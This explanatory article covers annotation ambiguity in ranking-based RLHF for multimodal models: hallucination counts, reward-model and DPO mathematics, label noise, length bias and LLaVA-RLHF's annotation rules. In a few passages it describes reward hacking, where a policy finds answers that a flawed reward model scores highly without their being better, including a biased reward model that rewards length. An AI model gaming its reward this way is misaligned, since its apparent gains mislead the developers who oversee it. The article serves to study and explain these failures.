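# Annotation ambiguity in ranking-based reinforcement learning from human feedback for multimodal models

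## How human rankings train a multimodal model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. In the ranking-based form, annotators compare two or more complete answers to the same request and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots, video games and text. Since 2023 they have also applied it to multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text and answer in text. Rankings of these models' answers are subject to annotation ambiguity. If two descriptions of an image each contain some true statements and some false ones, the task may not settle which should rank higher.

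A multimodal model usually joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a small connecting layer converts these into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the image, the request and what it has already written. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, has this design. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used it as the base for the first RLHF training of a multimodal model, described in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*.

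### Hallucinations and how to count them

A hallucination is a statement in a response that the image does not support. It may concern something that is not there at all, or get wrong something that is. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators correct the errors in answers to about 1,400 prompts, and sorted the corrections by kind:

| Kind | Example | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|
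| Objects | a cat where the image shows a dog, or a bird where there is none | 41.2% |
| Positions | a cup "on the table" that is on the floor | 20.3% |
| Counts | "three people" where there are two | 16.5% |
| Attributes | a red car described as blue | 10.0% |
| Actions | a man "running" who is standing still | 5.3% |

Miscellaneous errors made up the rest. These proportions come from one 2023 model and should not be assumed to hold for others. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) collected captions from a range of newer models and found that attribute errors were the most common kind for many of them. The kinds of error also vary with the type of image. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro were mostly misread text for charts and software screens, and mostly wrong spatial relations for film stills and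 posters.

Researchers summarize such errors with two rates. The response-level hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination. The mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated. Suppose a model writes ten descriptions and mentions ten objects in each:

- One false object in each of five descriptions gives a response-level rate of 5/10 = 50% and a mention-level rate of 5/100 = 5%.
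- Five false objects in a single description give a response-level rate of 1/10 = 10% and the same mention-level rate of 5%.

A model's response-level hallucination rate can be much higher than its mention-level rate. On Object HalBench, which checks the objects in a description against an exhaustive list of labels for the photograph, Yu and colleagues measured a response-level rate of 63.0% and a mention-level rate of 29.5% for LLaVA. For GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model of the time, the rates were 13.6% and 7.3%. The test covers only objects, however. When human annotators looked for every kind of error on a different set of 146 prompts, they found hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's responses.

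### Why long descriptions mix true and false claims

Part of the explanation is that a detailed description makes many separate claims, so even a low error rate per claim leaves a good chance that at least one is wrong. Saito and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe images and found errors in 6.5% of its sentences, with about 4.5 sentences per caption. If errors were independent, about 26% of such captions would contain at least one false sentence (1 − 0.935^4.5), and nearly all of those would also contain true ones.

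Longer captions of harder images more often than not mix accurate statements with errors. Wang and colleagues picked images likely to provoke hallucinations and had annotators check 1,000 captions of them by Gemini 3 Pro, averaging about 200 words. About 63% of the captions contained at least one hallucination, with rates ranging from 26% for natural scenes to 90% for posters. Yet the annotators marked only 1,724 errors, fewer than two per caption on average, so the typical flawed caption was mostly accurate, with a few wrong words.

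The risk of hallucination also changes over the course of a response. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports a hallucinated object in 6.67% of the first object-mentioning claims in captions by LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, and in 19.90% of claims from the fourth onward. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that length itself is not the cause. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the response when they cropped photographs to about a third of their area and, in a separate test, when they added two sentences of true description to the prompt. They suggest that a model under pressure to give a complete and non-repetitive answer runs out of things it can recognize and goes on to describe things it cannot. They tested only three older open models, and newer ones may not show a steady rise. Saito and colleagues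 found the fewest errors in the first sentence, the most in the second to fourth, and fewer again after the sixth, where captions tend to close with general remarks.

Wordier models do not necessarily hallucinate at a higher rate. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between caption length and apparent hallucination across models, but attributes it to a metric that counts word overlap with reference texts and so automatically penalizes long captions.

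A short answer may avoid false claims, but it also leaves things out, so coverage, meaning how much of what matters in the image a response mentions, has to be measured separately. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures it with an average of 74 multiple-choice questions per image, which a language model answers from the caption alone, with "uncertain" as one of the options. A wrong answer points to a false claim in the caption, and an "uncertain" points to a missing one. Coverage differed widely among the 13 models tested. An annotator who compares two descriptions has to weigh false claims and omissions at the same time.

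### Collecting the rankings

Training starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers so that it can follow requests. The model whose behavior the training is meant to change is called the policy, from this starting version onward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF today as one part of a longer process, between this first fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

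The developers sample several responses to the same prompt from the policy, and annotators rank them. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed annotators four to nine responses at a time, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each ranking is split into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, so ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. When several people judge the same responses, the developers also combine their judgments, which Coyne (2026) lists as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. If they use a majority vote, a narrow majority produces the same label as a unanimous one.

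Rankings can be easier for annotators to give than marks out of ten or better answers of their own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, found comparisons easier for people than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Its contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that, for text, relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons also fit directly into a simple statistical model of choice, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one reason they remain common.

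Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Annotators often disagree even when they compare only text. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted that judging a summary involves an arbitrary tradeoff between length and coverage. Differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that their larger model gained from human feedback.

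### Fitting the reward model

The reward model takes an image, a prompt and a response, and outputs a single number as a score. Sun and colleagues built theirs as a multimodal model with the same design as the policy, except that its final layer outputs a score instead of the next word.

To learn scores from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) for the scores of two responses to the same image and prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers *A* is then the logistic function of the difference:

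$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring response has a 73% probability, and with a three-point lead, 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Adding ten points to every response's score would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

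Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. With *I* for the image, *x* for the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> for the preferred response and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, the loss to be minimized is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over all preference pairs. A pair on which the preferred response leads by two points adds only 0.13 to this average. If it trails by two points, the pair adds 2.13, and training pushes the scores hard toward the recorded order.

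When annotators disagree, the best-fitting score difference depends on how their votes split. If seven in ten prefer *A* to *B* and every vote enters the data, the best-fitting score for *A* is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, the difference is zero. A difference of zero can mean that the responses are equally good, or that they have different strengths and weaknesses that people weigh differently, and the score does not distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark a pair as equal or as impossible to compare, and dropped the incomparable pairs from the data.

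Unlike the later work, they also compared video clips one or two seconds long, and their reward model scored each moment of a clip and added up the scores. Stiennon and colleagues gave each whole summary a single score, and the multimodal version did the same for each whole answer about an image.

### Training the policy

In the last step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to be maximized is

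$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(r(I,x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the average is over responses *y* that the policy produces. The second term penalizes differences between the policy and the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

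According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable for answers very different from these, so the policy may find ones that score well without being any better, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty limits how far the policy can shift toward answers with mistakenly high scores, but it does not correct those scores.

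The model receives a single reward after it completes a response. If a 200-word description includes one invented object, the whole description still gets one number. The training algorithm must therefore use the rewards from many responses to estimate which words affected the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Read backwards, this equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

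$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

The rescaling factor *Z* would be very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

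$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)$$

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect on pairs that the policy currently orders incorrectly. Training does not require fitting a reward model or sampling new responses.

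DPO still uses the same labels, so a fault in them also reaches the policy. Coyne therefore extends almost all of his analysis of RLHF annotation to DPO. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and Yu and colleagues observe that standard DPO treats all parts of that sum alike. If the preferred description of an image contains an invented object, the loss pushes the policy to make those words more likely, along with the accurate ones around them.

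## Two flawed descriptions of one photograph: what a single ranking records

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a table outside a café. A clock above the door reads ten past ten, and the doorway is empty. A model describes the photograph twice, and an annotator has to choose the better description.

| Claim | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| A woman sits at a café table | true | true |
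| She wears a green coat | true | true |
| A dog lies under the table | true | true |
| A bicycle leans against the wall | true | true |
| She is reading a newspaper | true | not mentioned |
| Two cups stand on the table | true | not mentioned |
| A chalkboard menu hangs by the door | true | not mentioned |
| The pavement is wet | true | not mentioned |
| The time on the clock | false ("half past three") | false ("ten to two") |
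| A waiter stands in the doorway | false | not mentioned |

Description A makes eight true claims and two false ones, and B makes four true claims and one false one. One claim in five is false in both. B has fewer errors, but A has twice as many true claims. An instruction to "choose the more accurate description" would not settle the ranking, because "more accurate" could mean either fewer errors, which favors B, or a lower share of errors, which is a tie.

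Three people could agree on every row of the table and still rank the two descriptions differently. This is annotation ambiguity, and it can arise even when every annotator is careful and sees the photograph clearly.

### How the weight on errors decides the vote

Suppose an annotator values a description at its number of true claims minus *w* times its number of false claims, so that *w* true claims offset one false claim.

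| Weight *w* | Value of A (8 − 2*w*) | Value of B (4 − *w*) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 6 | −4 | −2 | B |

A ranks higher whenever *w* is below 4. It has exactly twice as many claims of each kind as B, so its value is always twice B's. Annotators will therefore prefer A if they think a description with one error in five is better than nothing, and B if they think it is worse. Both views are reasonable, because a waiter who isn't there matters less to someone sorting holiday photographs than to a blind person who wants to know whether the doorway is clear.

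If all three votes enter the training data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score for A is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A and voted for it two times in three.

The votes also leave out how strongly each person feels. If the annotator whose weight is 6 is replaced by one whose weight is 20, the new annotator values A at −32 and B at −16, and the average of the three valuations now favors B by four points. The votes are still two to one for A, so the fitted score does not change. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result that Bradley-Terry training follows a Borda count, rather than maximizing average value, when annotators differ in ways the data do not record. A Borda count is a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others.

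A single vote contains even less information. Under this simple model, a vote for A implies only that the annotator's *w* is below 4. The label doesn't connect the preference to the newspaper, the cups or any other claim.

### The clock and the missing right answer

The term "annotation ambiguity" comes from the RLHF-V paper, where Yu and colleagues illustrate it with two descriptions of a photograph of a clock tower. One gives the time as 11:50 and mentions orange and pink flags. The other gives the time as about 11:20, puts the flags in the wrong corner and adds several people. The clock shows 15:26. Yu and colleagues write that annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking of such responses. They offer this as an observation about existing data, whereas later datasets measured agreement directly.

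They also point out that even a clear ranking would not reveal the right answer. If every annotator preferred description A of the café, the labels still wouldn't contain the correct time, "ten past ten". Training on this pair with DPO would make "half past three" more likely relative to "ten to two". Reinforcement learning could do better, but only if one of the policy's samples happens to include the correct time and the reward model can recognize it.

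To explain what a reward model learns from a ranking, Yu and colleagues split the difference *Y* between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

*Y*<sub>p</sub> is the behavior people truly prefer, such as being trustworthy and helpful. *Y*<sub>s</sub> is a shallow bias, a feature that correlates with preferred responses in the data but is unrelated to human judgment, such as frequent use of certain words. *Y*<sub>n</sub> is linguistic variance, the different ways of saying the same thing. A model that learns *Y*<sub>s</sub> is open to reward hacking. *Y*<sub>n</sub> does not bias the model, but more of it requires more labels to find *Y*<sub>p</sub>.

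In the café example, the extra true claims and the invented waiter belong to *Y*<sub>p</sub>. The difference between "a woman sits at a table" and "seated at a table is a woman" would belong to *Y*<sub>n</sub>. Length is a shallow bias if annotators reward words for their own sake, but part of the true preference if they want a fuller account. Nobody can measure the three parts from rankings alone, so the equation is best read as a way of sorting causes. It also treats the true preference as one quantity, but annotators with weights of 3 and 6 disagree about whether *Y*<sub>p</sub> favors A or B.

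### Why annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because they weigh flaws differently, and this seems to be a common cause in text data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Annotators took opposite sides on about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after the researchers had set aside cases of only slight preference. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, some with more than one. How much detail an answer should give played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect personal taste or an underspecified request, and that treating them as random noise is a mistake. Errors may matter more for image descriptions, which annotators can check against a picture.

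An annotator can also miss an error and count a false claim as true. Suppose each of the three café annotators has a 30% chance of missing any given false claim. The annotator with a weight of 6, who would otherwise always choose B, now chooses A in 38% of cases. The annotator with a weight of 3 switches from A to B in 15% of cases, after missing B's only error. A's share of the vote rises from 67% to 75%, and the fitted score gap rises from 0.69 to 1.08. In this example, missed errors favor A, the description with more errors.

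Annotators who have no preference must still pick one response, so they may choose at random or fall back on a habit such as taking the longer answer. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that many choices are weakly held. Fifty participants compared chatbot answers, and on some trials the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. Poor memory for unfamiliar text could explain part of this, so the result does not show that the original choices were guesses.

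### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose annotators would prefer one response with probability *p* if they made no mistakes, and that they record the opposite of what they mean in a fraction ε of cases, regardless of the content. The preferred response then wins with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

and, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show, the reward model fits *p*′ instead of *p*. For a true preference of 90%, the results are:

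| Share of labels flipped | Observed preference | Fitted score gap | Approximate data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |

The better response keeps a higher reward until half the labels are wrong, but its lead shrinks. The KL penalty does not shrink with it, so the policy learns a weaker preference for the better response. With β set to 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 9 when labels are clean and by 1.4 when 40% are flipped. Developers could reduce β to compensate, but not exactly, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 2.20 shrinks by about half and a gap of 0.41 by about two fifths.

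The last column follows from a bound that Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved for a corrected form of DPO. The error of the trained policy is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of preference pairs and *d* the number of parameters to estimate. To keep the bound at the same level, *n* must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof applies to a simplified class of policies, so the multipliers are a rough guide to how fast the cost rises. They cannot tell a developer how many pairs a real model needs.

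### What a habit of choosing the longer answer does

If annotators who cannot decide choose the longer answer 70% of the time, the best-fitting model gives longer answers a bonus of about 0.85 points on those pairs. The 95% margin of error on this bonus is about ±0.43 points with 100 such pairs and ±0.04 with 10,000. More data makes the estimate of the bonus more precise, even though the annotators have no preference between the answers.

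The bonus is smaller if most annotators have a preference. If 30% of comparisons are undecided and length doesn't affect the rest, longer answers win 56% of the time, and the bonus is about 0.24. But the policy can get this bonus on every prompt by writing more, which also tends to add false claims.

Testing the reward model on held-out pairs would not expose the problem if the same annotators labeled them. A model that has learned the habit matches their labels on 70% of the undecided pairs, compared with 50% for a model that has not. The usual measure of a reward model's quality would therefore be higher for the biased model.

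### How much can many pairs recover?

The argument so far concerns only one pair of descriptions, or one kind of pair, but reward models train on thousands, and other comparisons may settle what this one leaves open. Suppose each true claim adds *a* points to a score and each false claim subtracts *b*. The café pair gives one equation, 4*a* − *b* = 0.69. Now suppose that in pairs that are identical except for one extra false claim, 88% of votes go to the version without it. That gives *b* = 2.0, and so *a* = 0.67. The ratio *b*/*a* is about 3, which is an estimate of the annotators' typical weight *w*. The two kinds of comparison together determine the value of each kind of claim, even though neither label records which claims mattered.

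This is a strong objection to the claim that whole-answer rankings cannot teach a model about individual errors. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound supports the objection, since it goes to zero as pairs accumulate, even when some preferences are flipped at random. If ambiguity scatters votes at random, the model needs more data but eventually learns the same thing.

The proof, however, requires good coverage, meaning that the pairs must vary in each relevant feature independently of the others. Descriptions sampled from one model may not vary this way. If longer descriptions nearly always contain more true claims and more false ones, it is hard to tell from the data whether length, true claims or false claims explain the votes. In the café pair, all three roughly double.

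The reward model must also be able to tell a true claim from a false one. If it cannot read the clock, no number of rankings will make it score "half past three" and "ten past ten" differently. Even if it can, it learns a typical weight across annotators, which may suit neither the person with the holiday photographs nor the blind user. And if annotators' habits follow a pattern, as with length, the extra pairs reinforce it.

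### Experiments with ambiguous and flipped labels

An early test on real data came from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same set of dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in different orders, and averaged the ten score gaps for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favored the response that the human annotator had rejected. They then divided the pairs into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth:

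- Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs. Reversing the labels in these groups made them useful for training.
- Models trained on the next two tenths, where the average gap was close to zero, were right about 50% of the time.
- Models trained on the remaining tenths did much better.

One pair from the near-zero group consisted of two replies to a request for help with a running routine: "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" A preference between these seems uninformative. The researchers called the pairs with negative gaps "incorrect", but the method shows only that their labels conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data. A minority with consistent but unusual views would produce such labels too. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 held-out pairs with the largest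 gaps, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest gaps. This supports the sorting, though GPT-4 may share the majority's preferences.

Close pairs can still be useful in training. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that, in multimodal models, DPO quickly fits pairs in which the hallucinated answer is easy to spot and learns much less from pairs with subtle differences. Giving the subtle pairs more weight improved results. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the labels had different origins. In *DA-DPO*'s data, the worse answers came from a model that saw a weakened image or from a language model that inserted errors, so the correct order was largely known in advance. A model can learn a fine distinction from a close pair if the label is reliable but learns nothing if the label is a guess, so filtering out all close pairs removes useful data along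 with the guesses.

Wu's study also included an experiment that supports much of the arithmetic above. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Flipping 10% lowered the share of test pairs ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap was much more sensitive, falling by half at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula for *p*′ predicts halving at 19% for a pair with a true preference of 90%.

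To measure the effect on a model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and rescored the selected answers with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The answers selected by the reward model trained with half the labels flipped were no better than random ones. Yet that model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of available answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady apparent improvement.

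Two of the results suggest that random label errors do more than increase the amount of data needed. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random flips should not, in theory, add a preference for length, but a model trained on a weaker signal seems to rely more on features that are easy to detect. With half the labels flipped, the labels contained no information, yet the scores still ranked answers partly by length.

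In the other result, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Annotators are most likely to make errors on close pairs, but if they guess, they would reverse only about half of the labels. This would do less harm than Wu's test, which reversed every label in the chosen group.

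All of these experiments except the one by Qiu and colleagues used text alone.

### What votes, ties and corrected losses can repair

The simplest remedy is to ask several people and take the majority vote. If each of three annotators independently gets a pair right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if each picks the longer answer 70% of the time when undecided, the majority picks it 78% of the time, so voting strengthens the preference for length. Voting also turns the café votes into a plain win for A. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels scored pairs that annotators disagreed on about as decisively as pairs they agreed on.

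With soft labels, the developer records that A received two thirds of the votes, not just that it won, and the loss is smallest when the score gap is ln 2. This requires several votes per pair and does not remove the limit of a single score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by narrowing the gap. Zhang and colleagues saw overly decisive scores even when they trained on every individual vote.

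Fang and colleagues instead predict both an average score and a variance for each response. The variance would be informative in the café example, where the three annotators' values for A are twice as spread out as those for B. But comparisons alone cannot determine the variance, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that labeling whether each response clears a low bar for quality, and whether it clears a higher one, is enough to fix the scale. In their experiments, other reward models or AI raters supplied these labels.

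Another option is to let annotators declare a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds into DPO, each response has to win by a margin α:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

Here Δ is the score gap, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With α = 1, annotators call a tie 46% of the time when the scores are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by three points. The estimated gap depends on how developers handle ties. If 40% of annotators choose A, 10% choose B and 50% call a tie, dropping the ties gives a gap of 1.39. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, a common shortcut described in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), gives 0.62.

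A tie option gives undecided annotators an alternative to picking the longer answer. It doesn't resolve differences in how annotators weigh the flaws, since none of the three café annotators is undecided. A tie label can also combine two different judgments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses graded labels from "significantly better" downward and learns from the data how large a score gap each grade represents. Its middle grade covers both annotators who find two responses about equal and those who are unsure which is better.

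Noise-robust losses try to correct for random label flips. Label smoothing treats each label as, for example, 80% certain, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident but does not restore the gap that flips have removed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract part of the loss for the reversed label, weighted so that random flips cancel out on average. Wang, Liu and colleagues build the flips into the prediction by comparing each label with (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ) instead of σ(Δ). With this loss, a pair has almost no effect on training if the model strongly favors the opposite ranking.

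Wang, Liu and colleagues tested these methods on dialogue data, to which they added random flips. The figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the trained 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of its starting version:

| Training loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
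| Wang, Liu and colleagues' loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The corrected losses work well against random flips, but they treat dissent as error. The guarantees that Wang, Liu and colleagues prove assume that every pair has a right answer, which all annotators would choose if they made no mistakes, and the café pair has no such answer. If a developer sets ε to 20%, the correction turns the two-to-one vote into a true preference of 78%, and the gap grows from 0.69 to 1.25. If ε is one third, the dissenting vote counts entirely as error and the gap grows without limit. Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend choosing ε high enough to cover any likely noise, which makes this outcome more likely on divided pairs.

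A single flip rate also cannot describe errors that depend on the content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, partly from the lengths of the responses, and recovers flips that the researchers had introduced deliberately, but in real data nobody knows which labels are flipped. Annotators who like detail and annotators who pick the longer answer out of indecision can produce identical votes, so a correction that removes the indecisive votes would also remove the sincere ones. To tell them apart, developers would need information the ranking does not contain, such as who was undecided or which claims each annotator had checked.

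## LLaVA-RLHF: crowdworkers rank whole answers

The annotators for LLaVA-RLHF, the first multimodal model trained with RLHF, followed a fixed rule for weighing errors against detail. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for about $3,000. They took conversations about photographs that they had held back from fine-tuning and had the fine-tuned model write two new versions of the last answer, which workers then compared. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five multimodal preference datasets, and only LLaVA-RLHF's consisted of human rankings.

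### Honesty first, helpfulness on a tie

Workers were to put honesty before helpfulness. If only one answer contained a hallucination, or if both did but one "to a greater extent", they were to choose the more honest answer. If neither did, they were to choose the more helpful one. The form had two questions: which response has fewer hallucinations and, if they tie, which is more helpful or less incorrect.

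This rule settles the café pair in favor of description B, which has one error while A has two. It amounts to making the weight *w* so large that no number of true claims can make up for one more false one. Someone sorting holiday photographs and someone thinking of a blind user would have to give the same label. The rule also ranks a one-line description with no errors above a full one with one error. Workers who applied it consistently would often have preferred the shorter answer, since longer answers tend to contain more errors.

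It helps less when both answers hallucinate in different ways. Suppose one description of the café invents a waiter and the other misreads the clock. They are tied by count, but "to a greater extent" could also refer to how serious an error is, in which case the worker has to decide whether an invented waiter is worse than a wrong time. The instruction and the form also differ in their wording on ties. Under the instruction, workers consider helpfulness only when neither answer hallucinates, while on the form they consider it after any tie.

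Workers also had to decide what counts as a hallucination. One worked example they received shows a crowded street. The first answer mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the second mentions a man with an umbrella. The provided solution ranks the second answer higher because its only error is the umbrella, which nobody is holding, while the first has two errors: no vehicles are parked there, and the street has "an Apple shop but no Apple store". A worker who did not distinguish a shop from a store would count one error in each answer and call a tie.

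According to the explanation in another example, about a sleeping cat, Response 1 puts the paws in the wrong place and Response 2 is factual. But the label above the explanation marks Response 1 as having fewer hallucinations. This is presumably a mistake, but if workers saw the example in that form, it taught them the opposite of the rule.

How much ambiguity remained depends on how often both answers were flawed. If each answer independently had a 60% chance of containing a hallucination, 36% of pairs would have two flawed answers, 48% would have one and 16% would have none. Two samples from one model tend to go wrong on the same images, so the share of pairs with two flawed answers would be higher than 36%. Sun and colleagues did not report the share of ties or how often two workers agreed on the same pair, so the amount of ambiguity is unknown.

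### One reward model for both aims

The training data recorded which answer the worker preferred, but not which of the two questions decided that preference. Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on all the data, although they wrote that they were considering a separate one for honesty, whose score would take priority.

Merging the two aims can teach a reward model to favor length even if every label is correct. Suppose longer answers win 75% of the pairs decided by helpfulness but only 40% of those decided by hallucinations. If each kind makes up half the pairs, longer answers win 57.5% overall. A reward model that cannot detect hallucinations will then learn a length bonus of about 0.30 points. One that can detect them will learn to penalize them, so an answer padded with false claims will gain much less. If hallucinations decided three quarters of the pairs instead, longer answers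 would win slightly less than half the time, and even a model that cannot detect hallucinations would learn no length bonus.

In this example, the workers find the longer answers more helpful, unlike undecided annotators who pick the longer one out of habit. Sun and colleagues released the 10,000 comparisons, so anyone can check how often the longer answer won.

### Two tests with different priorities

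Sun and colleagues relied mainly on two tests. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality with 90 instructions about images, divided into conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. GPT-4 rates the model's answers from 1 to 10, along with reference answers written by text-only GPT-4. The model's score is its total rating as a percentage of the reference answers' total, so it can exceed 100.

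Sun and colleagues created MMHal-Bench for the study to measure hallucination. Its 96 questions cover eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the picture. The researchers chose questions that the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated on. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. An answer without hallucinations gets 3 to 6, depending on how informative it is, and an answer with one gets 0 to 2. A detailed answer with a single false claim therefore scores below an uninformative answer with none. This scoring is close to the crowdworkers' priority rule and has the same side effect. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

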